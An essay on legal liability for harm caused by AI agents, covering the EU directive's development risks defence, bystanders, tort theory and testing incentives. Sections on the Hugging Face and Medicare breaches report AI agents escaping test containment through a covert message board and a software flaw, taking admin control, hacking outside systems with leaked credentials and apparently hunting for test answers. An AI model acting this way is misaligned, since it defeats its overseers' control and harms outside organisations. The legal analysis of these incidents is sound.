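The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 remains in force and its wording of the defence is more generous to producers. That wording has mattered less than the Commission feared, because Burton relied on the text of the 1985 directive in the blood case. The larger difference now is in how the two regimes treat software. If Freshfields is right that British strict liability probably covers AI only inside a physical object, the neighbour hit by the mower could claim under the Act, but a user injured by purely online software would have to prove negligence.

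This may change. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, published its consultation paper *Product liability* on 8 October 2026 and is taking responses until 14 January 2027. According to Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, the government also plans to consult next year on who should pay for cyber breaches, building on the Law Commission's review.

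Northern Ireland, unlike the rest of the UK, has to implement the EU directive by the same deadline as the member states, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains. Faegre Drinker found in June that it had made no significant progress. The same agent could eventually be subject to different rules in Belfast and Liverpool.

### Whether the defence suits AI

Izquierdo Grau doubts that a defence designed with medicines in mind suits AI. Most scholars who have considered the question also want to deny the defence to AI companies, arguing that companies that sell an unpredictable product must accept the risk of what it does. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, whom Izquierdo Grau quotes, expect the defence to play a key role in accidents involving automated vehicles, especially those with learning algorithms.

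Izquierdo Grau argues that AI is less unpredictable than it seems. A self-driving car decides on the basis of data that it and the rest of its fleet have gathered, so its manufacturer can broadly foresee its decisions. Any remaining unpredictability is a risk inherent in all AI products, and therefore a known one. The claim about data is weaker. Fleet data covers ordinary driving well, but rare situations cause many of the worst accidents, and a new household agent has no such data. The claim that unpredictability is a known risk is more serious, because if it is right, no AI developer can use the defence.

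The preamble gives that claim some support, since it says that a manufacturer whose product has "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. The blood case seems to support the claim too, since the authority knew that some bags were infected, just as a developer knows that some outputs will be wrong.

But the blood authority also knew which disease the blood carried and how patients caught it. If a completely new virus had entered the blood supply, the general knowledge that blood can carry viruses would not have made that virus a known danger, and Burton's allowance for the first appearance of a problem would have applied. The knowledge that AI makes mistakes is similarly general.

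The directive's articles also count against excluding AI from the defence entirely. If the defence never covered AI, a country would not need the procedure in Article 18 to deny it to AI developers. The sentence about unexpected behaviour is in the preamble, which cannot override the articles, and it concerns how to decide whether a product is defective, a question that comes before the defence.

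The defence in Article 11 depends on whether anyone could have discovered the "defectiveness", which in this case is the agent's tendency to carry values from one task into another. That one flaw caused the wrong account number, the wrong dose and the wrong boundary. Developers would prefer to treat each unforeseen behaviour as a new development risk, arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect because nobody had ever seen an agent copy the dose of one medicine into the order for another. This confuses the accident with its cause. If each error counted as a separate defect, the developer could plead the defence for all three, and strict liability would protect people less than negligence, which requires a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm.

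The defence is best limited to kinds of failure that were new to everyone and that no available method would have revealed. Even then, it leaves some early victims without compensation. Suppose 100,000 households use the agent and the flaw injures ten of them a year. If the first injury makes the flaw discoverable, one victim goes without compensation. If the flaw stays undiscoverable for six months, about five do. A developer that neglected to read its logs should not benefit from the defence, because the test is what anyone could have discovered, but a developer that kept no logs may benefit unless the law required it to keep them.

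Izquierdo Grau would keep the defence for medicines and food, but thinks that applying it to AI would be extremely difficult. Hungary has done almost the reverse, limiting the defence for medicines and keeping it for software. There is a good argument for Izquierdo Grau's approach, because a drug company cannot change a pill that a patient has already swallowed, while a developer can quickly correct an agent. Medicines also go through clinical trials before sale, and few AI agents face anything comparable, so an AI developer's claim that nobody could have known about a defect is less convincing. But the directive lets each country decide whether to restrict the defence, and developers can raise it unless a country does so for AI.

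### The three losses under the directive

The user's lost savings are a pure economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. The Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability, which might have helped with such claims. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament.

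A claimant might also point out that the directive covers the corruption of private data and all material losses that result from it. If the agent had overwritten the user's stored list of payees, and the bank had then paid the wrong person, the user could argue that the lost money resulted from corrupted data. A court might well reject this argument and treat the loss as pure economic loss. The argument is not available if the agent merely typed an old number into one transfer, because that corrupted no data.

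The user can recover medical costs and lost income from the hospital stay, while payment for pain and suffering depends on national law. The user can claim the full amount from the developer or from a deployer that put its name on the agent, and those companies can then divide the cost between themselves. If the developer was a small software firm and the deployer had agreed not to seek reimbursement from it, the deployer bears the whole cost.

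The neighbour has the same rights as the user, although the neighbour bought nothing. If the development risks defence defeats both claims, the directive allows a country to compensate the neighbour and the user through a special scheme, but does not require it to.

If the mower also wrecked the neighbour's garden shed, the companies would have to pay for that too, and the new directive has abolished the old €500 threshold for property damage. If the neighbour ran a plant nursery and the mower destroyed the stock, the directive would not cover the plants, because it excludes property used only for business. A van that the neighbour used for both deliveries and family trips would be covered, but data files used even partly for work would not. If a company owned the nursery, it could not claim under the directive at all, because only natural persons can.

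## People harmed by AI they did not choose to use

The neighbour whom the robot mower injured never subscribed to the household agent, accepted its terms or read its warnings, so the developer can hardly argue that the neighbour assumed the risk or is bound by the contract. If the home-services firm has promised to cover the developer's losses, that affects only which company pays the neighbour. A warning to the user can occasionally defeat an outsider's claim, as it did in *Walters v. OpenAI*, but only because that was a defamation claim, which depends on what the reader believed.

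Defences based on what anyone could have discovered about a product apply equally whether the victim was a subscriber or a passer-by. If the flaw was a development risk, meaning that nobody could have discovered it, the passer-by bears a loss caused by a system they did not choose and gained nothing from.

Suppose again that 100,000 households use the agent and the flaw injures ten people a year, five of them neighbours, at an average cost of $80,000 each. Spread across all subscriptions, the neighbours' losses would come to $4 per household a year. If the defence succeeds, each subscriber saves that $4 a year, while each injured neighbour bears an average loss of $80,000. The developer could not have included the $4 in its original price because nobody knew about the flaw, but it could collect the money from later subscribers.

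American judges have recognized that bystanders are less able than buyers to protect themselves from defective products. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the drive shaft fell out of a nearly new car, which crossed the road and hit another vehicle. California's highest court allowed the people in the other vehicle to sue under strict liability. It reasoned that buyers can at least inspect goods and choose a reputable seller, so "bystanders should be entitled to greater protection than the consumer or user". But the court was considering reasonably foreseeable injuries, and the state-of-the-art rules that courts and legislatures have adopted since generally give bystanders no extra protection.

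### Who ought to bear the loss

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that victims have a right to compensation when a risk is "greater in degree and different in order" than those they create themselves. People constantly expose each other to risk, and Fletcher thought that nobody can complain about a risk of the same kind and size as the one they impose in return. Two pilots sharing the same airspace impose similar risks on each other, but when a plane falls on a house, the homeowner has imposed no comparable risk on the pilot.

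A neighbour with an ordinary lawnmower imposes no comparable risk on a household with an AI agent. If every house on the street had an agent in ten years, the risks would be roughly mutual and the neighbour's complaint would be weaker. Fletcher's argument therefore favours bystanders most during the early adoption period, when developers can also most plausibly say that nobody knew of the danger.

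Fletcher's theory does not settle the matter, though, because it excuses unavoidable ignorance, and a developer could use this to justify the development risks defence. One answer is that the developer, though ignorant of the particular flaw, knows it is releasing a system it cannot fully test, since, as Herbosch points out, developers eventually stop testing while flaws remain. Releasing the system despite knowing this gives the developer a weaker excuse than someone with no reason for doubt. This answer is less convincing for a wholly new kind of accident, because any new product might fail in an unexpected way.

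A different argument is that whoever profits from a risk should bear its losses. The French jurists Raymond Saleilles and Louis Josserand developed this idea in 1897, when machines were injuring factory workers who could not prove that anyone had been careless. With AI, it is harder to say who profits. The developer earns fees, though a young one may be losing money on every customer. The home-services firm earns a margin, and the subscriber gets a cheaply cut lawn. The principle works better if it applies to the businesses that run the activity, usually the developer or the deployer, because they can pass the cost on to everyone who benefits.

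Defenders of the existing rules reply that the public shares the benefits of new technology. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a paper mill's steam boiler exploded and flew into a neighbour's buildings. A New York appeal court refused to award compensation without proof of negligence. It reasoned that everyone needs factories and machinery, and that the neighbour was compensated by "the general good, in which he shares" and by the right to install a boiler too. Holmes gave similar reasons for leaving losses where they fall. Defenders today could argue that a bystander harmed by AI may one day take a medicine that AI helped to discover, just as most people now benefit from technologies that injured somebody early on.

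In *Bamford v. Turnley* (1862), a dispute over smoke from brick kilns, the English judge Baron Bramwell rejected the argument that public benefit justifies leaving one neighbour to bear the loss. He observed that a railway benefits the public only if its gains are large enough to cover the losses it causes, and that nobody thinks a railway company should get its land for nothing. By the same reasoning, a technology's public benefit is a good reason to allow it, but does not explain why the people it injures should bear the losses.

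Bramwell's answer is incomplete because he assumed that the company could collect most of the benefit it created. Rivals copy an AI developer's discoveries and customers often value the product at more than its price, so a developer that paid for every injury would bear all the losses and keep only part of the gains. That might justify a public subsidy, but it would be strange to make the bystanders who happened to be injured pay for it.

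### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the case over a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash in Key Largo, a jury assigned 67% of the blame to George McGee, who had chosen to use Autopilot, and 33% to Tesla, which made it. The jury valued the losses from Naibel Benavides's death and the injuries to her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, at $129 million.

Florida defendants generally pay only their own share of compensation, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million. The other $86 million was McGee's share. He had settled with the victims earlier for an undisclosed sum, but few private drivers could pay close to that much. Without punitive damages, Angulo and the Benavides family would probably have carried most of their own losses, although they had done nothing wrong. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which more than covered the shortfall. However, those damages punish serious misconduct,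 so a bystander can't count on them after an ordinary design error.

Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would have to pay the bystander in full and then try to recover part of the money from the driver.

Tesla argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. It also made a state-of-the-art argument that no car available then or since would have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers answered that Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to the motorways it was designed for. US crash investigators had recommended such restrictions in 2017, two years before the crash. The victims therefore had evidence of a documented danger and a feasible remedy, which the victim of a true development risk would lack.

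Tesla said in August 2025 that it would appeal the verdict. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn it or order a new trial. Almost seven years after the crash, the victims still had no final result.

### Hugging Face and the plaintiff who did not sue

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The most detailed public account is in a lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, which drew largely on OpenAI's own technical report. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI was measuring an unreleased model's hacking ability without the filters that normally stop a model from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet, apart from an internal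 copy of a software tool called Artifactory.

The agents turned the tool into a hidden message board. By 26 May they had used a flaw in it to reach the internet, and on 26 June they took administrator control of the tool. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. On 10 and 11 July, agents entered Hugging Face with leaked credentials and uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose more confidential information. According to LASST, about 700 agents were involved.

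Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to their cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face also had to investigate the attack. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that commercial AI tools refused to analyse the malicious code, so the company used an open model on its own machines to review more than 17,000 actions.

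Hugging Face probably had a good claim for these costs. California's computer crime statute lets the owner of a computer system sue an intruder for the cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had no plans to sue. Instead, he asked OpenAI for a complete record of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build security tools.

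In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Delangue blamed the breach on engineers' mistakes and compared an AI agent to a dishwasher, which people leave running unattended even though it might leak. But someone else's agent harmed Hugging Face, so the company was more like the downstairs neighbour than the dishwasher's owner. Delangue also insisted that such attacks must stay illegal and that companies must answer for their agents.

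LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told *Wired* that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not, and that there were "structural reasons" for its inaction. He may have meant that Hugging Face has little to gain from suing one of the AI industry's largest firms because it hosts models for much of that industry. A victim who has a legal right to compensation but never uses it still bears the loss.

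### LASST's claim and OpenAI's answer

LASST sued in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing others to access them, without permission. Only the owner or lessee of a computer system can sue for compensation under that statute. LASST therefore relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants challenge business practices that break other laws but does not let them collect damages. LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents.

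LASST also argues that OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions is an unfair business practice (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It contrasts this with an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

Private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property themselves. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the breach instead of working on other projects. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's highest court ruled that an organisation can meet the requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission, provided it was not just preparing a lawsuit. OpenAI can argue that explaining AI incidents to the public is ordinary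 work for a group like LASST.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the breach serious and said the company had taken a series of actions in response, but described the suit as "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a broader case on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 testing incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27. Incidents from before July would be the most useful for proving that OpenAI could have foreseen the breach. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, but these would go to public funds and would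 not reimburse Hugging Face.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. The complaint may be fair, but it is a risky argument in a negligence case, because a danger is hard to describe as unforeseeable once the whole industry has identified it.

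### Blaming the AI under section 1714.46

LASST relies heavily on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which Assembly Bill 316 added from 1 January 2026. Under this section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Air Canada made a similar argument when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Because the section covers users as well as companies, the subscriber could not answer the injured neighbour's claim by arguing that the agent had made its own decision.

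The section does not make anyone liable. The claimant still has to prove a case, and the defendant keeps its other defences and can present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. In the neighbour's case, each of these could matter:

- On causation, the developer could show that the mower's steering had failed, or that the subscriber had typed in the wrong boundary.
- On fault, it could show that it had tested the agent as carefully as a reasonable company would.
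- It could also blame the home-services firm. In California, each defendant at fault can owe the whole of the neighbour's medical bills and lost income, but only its own share of the payment for pain and suffering.

Foreseeability causes the most difficulty. Courts have traditionally released a defendant when an independent and unforeseeable act came between its conduct and the injury. Under section 1714.46, a developer can no longer treat an agent's decision as such an act merely because the agent made it alone. But it can still argue that nobody could have predicted the decision, and a jury may hear the two arguments as much the same. Courts could keep them apart by requiring the developer to identify what was unknown and explain why no test would have revealed it. If the developer can do that, the harm is a true development risk and the neighbour still loses, as they would have before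 the section was enacted.

The section also fits LASST's case awkwardly. It refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but LASST's harm consists of staff time, and the company that the agents hacked is not a party. The computer crime statute also requires that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which OpenAI could deny. That denial would concern what OpenAI's own people knew, so it would not be a claim that the agents acted autonomously.

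In reply, LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. It also cites a report by the research nonprofit METR, which found that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Courts normally treat what employees know in the course of their work as the company's knowledge, but whether they would treat a model's written reasoning the same way is an open question. Wilful blindness looks like the safer argument. According to LASST's own timeline, OpenAI took the compromised tool offline five days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

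### Harm before anything is sold

The model in the Hugging Face tests was not for sale, which means much of the law that protects bystanders does not apply. American product liability generally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A claimant could argue that testing a system counts as putting it into service, but the test would have to take place in the EU. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive anyway, because companies are excluded. Its individual customers could not claim for copied files either, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of data but not its disclosure.

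Hacking laws apply even when the victim bought nothing, but legislators wrote them for human intruders. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, a note from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that a company could face criminal and civil liability under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it disabled safeguards and left a capable model connected to outside networks. They rely on a provision about recklessly causing damage, but it applies only if the access itself was intentional.

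Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld a student's conviction for releasing a program that copied itself across thousands of computers and did more damage than he intended. But Morris wanted his program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI tried, however inadequately, to keep its agents contained. The case would help a claimant more if there were evidence that staff knew the agents were getting out and let them continue.

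British law may have a similar gap. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the Computer Misuse Act 1990 probably covers what the agents reportedly did, but that it is less clear how the Act applies if OpenAI was only negligent or reckless in containing them.

The Trump administration has argued that existing liability law is a better way to keep AI safe than new rules. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is less confident. He warned that an AI agent could do things that would be crimes for a human, "and yet no one ..." (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Members of Congress have proposed bills that would make developers liable for some of these harms.

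Negligence is the claim most likely to succeed, because it requires no sale and no intention to break in. A company that tests hacking tools has to take reasonable care that they do not reach outsiders, and it would struggle to argue that hacking was an unforeseeable result. The May escape may have surprised OpenAI, but if LASST's dates are right, the July attack should have been much less surprising. The main obstacle is that courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely economic loss, such as the money Hugging Face spent investigating the breach.

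A careful laboratory might still harm someone. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Testing hacking agents is similar in that few people do it and precautions may fail. But under the American Law Institute's more recent guidance, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm, which would exclude stolen data and dangers that nobody could have foreseen.

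Victims of AI testing may not know they have a claim. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its test records and found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left test environments connected to the internet. Meta blamed an outside evaluator, Irregular, for a similar error, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. When an outside evaluator is involved, a victim would have to sue both the developer and the evaluator, and each could blame the other.

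### The Australian Medicare portal

The same problem affected the Australian government. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

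The Australian government had no agreement with OpenAI that covered such an intrusion, and it gained nothing from it. Unless OpenAI reimburses it, taxpayers pay for investigating the breach and for checking and securing the portal. Most of that cost is likely to be officials' time, which is hard to itemise in a claim. A government can sue, but a lawsuit over a minor loss could easily cost more than the loss.

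The three-month delay could have harmed individuals more if the portal had exposed personal records, because they would have had no reason during that time to watch for fraud or change their details. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but they must prove that the invasion was intentional or reckless. They would have no claim under that law if a developer had merely been careless about where its agent could go.

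## Do the defences encourage or weaken investment in safety?

Leaving an injured neighbour without compensation would be easier to justify if it made AI safer or more useful for everyone else. Supporters of the state-of-the-art and development risks defences believe it does, because developers who are not liable for unknowable dangers will release and improve products sooner. Critics say the protection also gives developers a reason not to look for dangers.

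### The case for the defences

The threat of liability cannot make a developer guard against a danger that no test or theory would have revealed, because a developer can repair only the flaws it knows about. If it has to pay for the resulting harm anyway, it will treat the payments as a cost of selling the product. It will charge more, sell less or keep the product off the market, but it will not become more careful.

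A smaller supply also does harm, because people wait longer for tools that would have saved them time or money, or protected their health. Many failures come to light only when large numbers of people use a product, so a slower release also delays the discovery of dangers. If all this is right, the defences help society learn faster without reducing safety.

Developers choose how much to spend on testing, and that choice affects what they find. In the argument, however, whether a flaw is discoverable doesn't depend on what anyone does.

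### Four rules and one flaw

Suppose the developer of the household agent thinks the agent has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $10m of harm. A $1m test would reveal the flaw for certain. The developer could repair the flaw for $0.5m, but only after finding it. If the developer releases the agent untested, the expected harm is $2m. If it tests, it spends $1m on the test and has a 20% chance of spending another $0.5m on the repair, or $1.1m on average. Testing therefore saves society $0.9m on average.

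Under strict liability the developer compares the same two figures. It would pay $2.0m on average without the test and $1.1m with it, so it tests.

A defence that depended only on what this developer actually knew would reverse the decision. If the developer ran no test, it would not know about the flaw, so it would keep the defence and pay nothing. If it ran the test and found the flaw, it would have to repair the flaw or lose the defence. Since testing would cost $1.1m, the developer would not test, and the victims would bear the $2.0m.

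*Feldman*, the New Jersey drug case, avoids that result because its standard is what the manufacturer should have known from reasonably obtainable information. If courts take this to include the results of any test worth its cost, a developer that skips the $1m test must pay for the harm, so it will run the test.

If the test costs $3m instead, testing costs $3.1m on average and prevents only $2.0m of harm, so no developer will test under any of these rules. A strictly liable developer would rather pay the $2.0m. A developer with a defence of the *Feldman* kind pays nothing, because a reasonable company would have skipped the test too, so the defence changes only who bears the loss. In this example, testing is worth the money only if the test costs less than $1.9m.

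The European defence works differently for the expensive test. The defence fails if any accessible method would have revealed the flaw, whatever its cost, so the developer pays even though it was right not to test.

| Rule | Test costs $1m | Test costs $3m |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability without a defence | Developer tests and bears $1.1m | No test; developer bears $2.0m |
| Defence based on what the developer knew | No test; victims bear $2.0m | No test; victims bear $2.0m |
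| Defence based on what worthwhile testing would have shown | Developer tests and bears $1.1m | No test; victims bear $2.0m |
| European defence, based on accessible knowledge | Developer tests and bears $1.1m | No test; developer bears $2.0m |

Judges and juries will sometimes misjudge which tests were worthwhile. Mistakes in favour of developers reduce safety, while mistakes in favour of claimants mostly raise prices and discourage releases. If a developer that skips the $1m test is wrongly excused more than 45% of the time, its expected liability falls below $1.1m and it stops testing. If a developer is wrongly blamed for skipping the $3m test, its expected liability is $2.0m, so it still has no reason to spend $3.1m on testing. Juries may be more prone to mistakes in favour of claimants, because after an accident a $3m test looks cheap beside $10m of harm and it is easy to forget that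 the chance of a flaw was only 20%.

### Research decides what is discoverable

The test in the example already exists, but with a new technology somebody often has to invent it. If the $1m is the cost of research that would produce the test, the research is still worth doing, but the European defence gives the developer no reason to do it, because the defence is available until someone's research makes the flaw discoverable. The European rule therefore encourages developers to apply known methods but not to develop new ones. This is the strongest objection to the claim that nobody can guard against the undiscoverable, and the New Jersey judges in *Beshada* had it in mind when they said that what is knowable depends partly on what industry spends on safety research.

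Boyd and Ingberman (1995), in *Should 'State of the Art' Safety Be a Defense Against Liability?*, found that the American defence's effect on safety depends on whether courts define "state of the art" by technological advancement or by customary practice. If no company runs the $1m test, a court that looks at custom would excuse them all, while one that looks at what the technology allowed would hold them all liable.

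Research also helps companies that did not pay for it. Suppose two developers build agents on the same model, so that both have the flaw or neither does, and one $3m test would serve both. Together they would spend $3.2m, including repairs, to avoid $4.0m of expected harm, so the test is now worth running. Neither would run it alone, but under strict liability each stands to save $1.9m after repairs, which gives them a reason to share the cost. They have no such reason if a court judges each company's testing separately and excuses them both.

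A developer can also limit the harm from a flaw it cannot find. Suppose no test would reveal the flaw, but the developer could first release the agent to a small group of households, losing $1m in profit from the delay. If the flaw exists, the developer would discover it after $0.5m of harm and repair it for another $0.5m before the full release. The average cost is $1.2m, below the $2.0m of harm from releasing the agent to everyone at once. A strictly liable developer would choose the slower release, but one that expected the development risks defence to succeed would release to everyone at once rather than give up $1m to prevent harm it would not have to pay for.

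The new European rule on the period of control partly addresses this point because it gives the developer a reason to react quickly once a failure appears, but it does little to make the developer expose fewer people at the start.

### Paying for knowledge

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the general problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, he showed that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. The company pays for all the harm it causes, so it gains whatever its research saves. Whether a negligence rule works as well depends partly on whether courts consider the decision to investigate or only the company's precautions.

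Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued in another 1992 article that negligence can even make companies gather too much information. If the repair in the example prevented only half of the $10m harm, the test would be worth at most $0.9m to society. Suppose a court held the developer liable for all the harm if the repair was missing and for none if it was in place. By testing and repairing, the developer would escape all $2.0m of expected liability, even though victims would still suffer half the harm. It would therefore pay up to $1.9m for the test.

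Shavell assumed that companies had no insurance and did not mind risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle model companies that dislike risk and can buy insurance. A company that does not know how dangerous its product is can insure at an average premium. If it investigates, it may learn that its product is the dangerous kind and costs more to insure, so it may prefer not to know. In their model, this can happen under strict liability as well as negligence.

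Bajtelsmit and Thistle also assume, following Kaplow, that information is useful only if a company has it before it decides how much care to take. That assumption fits a company that has no further contact with a machine after selling it. A developer that can update its agent keeps making that decision after release, so it can use information from the first accidents to prevent later ones.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that the threat of liability discourages leading developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends heavily on them to find those risks. Ramakrishnan thinks changes to liability rules cannot adequately solve this problem, so governments or credible independent experts need the power to check that developers investigate properly.

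The worry applies to strict liability too, because a developer's own test report can help a claimant prove what caused the accident or justify punitive damages. A defence based on ignorance adds to the worry, because the report can also defeat that defence. Publishing is risky for the same reason. If Mr Justice Burton was right in the English blood case that research inside a company's laboratory is inaccessible to others, a small developer that publishes its discovery of a new type of failure may remove the defence for its whole industry.

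Developers sometimes disclose what they find, as Anthropic did when it reported its own models' break-ins. Reputation and pressure from regulators can outweigh the legal risk, though the incidents that developers keep quiet are hard to count.

Courts could avoid asking what a developer knew by judging the product with hindsight. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, notes that although the law is unsettled, courts often do this by admitting information that emerged only through the product's use. He examines how such hindsight affects manufacturers' incentives, using asbestos as his main example.

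In the household agent's case, a court using hindsight would hold the developer liable because a $0.5m repair would have prevented $10m of harm, even if no test could have found the flaw. The developer would therefore behave as it would under strict liability and run the $1m test but not the $3m one. The outcome would differ from strict liability only if the repair cost more than the harm it prevented. If it had cost $12m, for example, the court would excuse the developer.

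If products are judged in hindsight, jurors also do not have to decide what was knowable at the time, the question that troubled the judges in *Beshada*. But developers then pay for harm from dangers they could not have found, which is what supporters of the defences object to.

### Liability as a limit on supply

Supporters are right that a developer cannot respond to liability for an undiscoverable flaw by designing the product more carefully. It can only sell less, sell more slowly or charge more. But selling less is sometimes the right response. Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much they do it. Someone who keeps a vicious dog on a strong lead has taken care, yet the dog still bites people occasionally, and the number of bites depends on how often the owner walks it. Negligence law usually makes the owner liable only if the lead was inadequate, whereas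 strict liability also makes the owner take the remaining bites into account when deciding whether to keep such a dog.

The same reasoning applies to the agent with the $3m test. Suppose the agent is worth $1.5m more to the developer and its customers than it costs to build and run, but its expected harm to neighbours and other outsiders is $2.0m. Releasing it would make society $0.5m poorer. A strictly liable developer would hold it back, while a developer with a successful defence would release it, because other people would bear the harm.

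If the release also brought $1m of benefits to people who neither make nor buy the agent, such as rival companies that learn from its design, it would make society $0.5m richer. A strictly liable developer would still hold the agent back, because it would pay for all the harm and receive none of that $1m. With the defence, the developer would release it.

This is a better argument for the defences than the claim that they do not affect safety. Ramakrishnan makes a version of it when defending negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models that underlie chatbots and agents. A court deciding whether a developer was careless can take account of benefits to outsiders, while strict liability makes the developer pay for harm to outsiders without crediting it for those benefits. But Ramakrishnan does not want negligence to shield developers too much.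 Courts should let a claimant reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something close to a crime, or plainly fails to behave as safely as people may legitimately expect. The developer would then have a strong reason to show what it had tested.

The argument's weakness is that the defences do not depend on how useful a product is to outsiders. An agent that teaches nobody anything gets the same protection as one that advances medicine. A government that wanted to reward outside benefits could pay for them directly, for instance through research grants, instead of making injured people fund them. Someone would still have to estimate the benefits, which is hard in the early years, when even the developer does not know what its product will be used for.

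### Can price do the work of liability?

Customers can reward safety even if the law does not. Suppose the developer would never pay for the flaw, but customers know about the 20% risk and can see whether the developer has run the $1m test. If all the harm would fall on them, they will pay $2.0m less in total for an untested agent. The developer tests, because $1.1m is less than $2.0m. In a market like this, the defences do not reduce safety, and strict liability adds only legal costs.

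If half the harm would fall on neighbours and other third parties, customers count only their own half and demand a discount of $1.0m. The test costs the developer $1.1m, so it is no longer profitable, although society would still gain $0.9m from it. The developer and its customers are looking after their own interests, but third parties have no part in setting the price.

If the law made customers pay for the neighbours' losses, customers would again demand the full $2.0m discount, and the price would again reflect those losses. Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier showed in 2005 that making users solely liable can work perfectly, provided they can afford to pay and can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. But few subscribers to a household agent could pay for a serious injury, as the crash in Key Largo showed.

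Customers may not insist on safety even for their own protection. Logue points out in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using AI products. A customer whose insurer would pay the hospital bill has less reason to pay extra for a safer agent, so the discount shrinks further.

The greatest difficulty is that customers cannot see a developer's testing. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) shows that if buyers cannot observe how much a developer has spent on accuracy, extra spending does not change what they will pay, so a developer that bears no liability has no reason to spend anything. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the level of accuracy that is public knowledge. If buyers can observe accuracy and are themselves liable for the harm, the price gives the developer exactly the right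 incentive to invest in accuracy.

Their model covers a single sale, so it leaves out developers that hope to sell next year's version to the same people. Reputation can partly make up for what buyers cannot see, but it works slowly, and rare failures may not affect it for years. A developer can also make a promise that would be expensive to honour if its product were bad. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's offer to protect paying customers from copyright claims works this way, because it gives Microsoft a reason to avoid infringements. However, AI companies' standard terms mostly cap what the company will pay.

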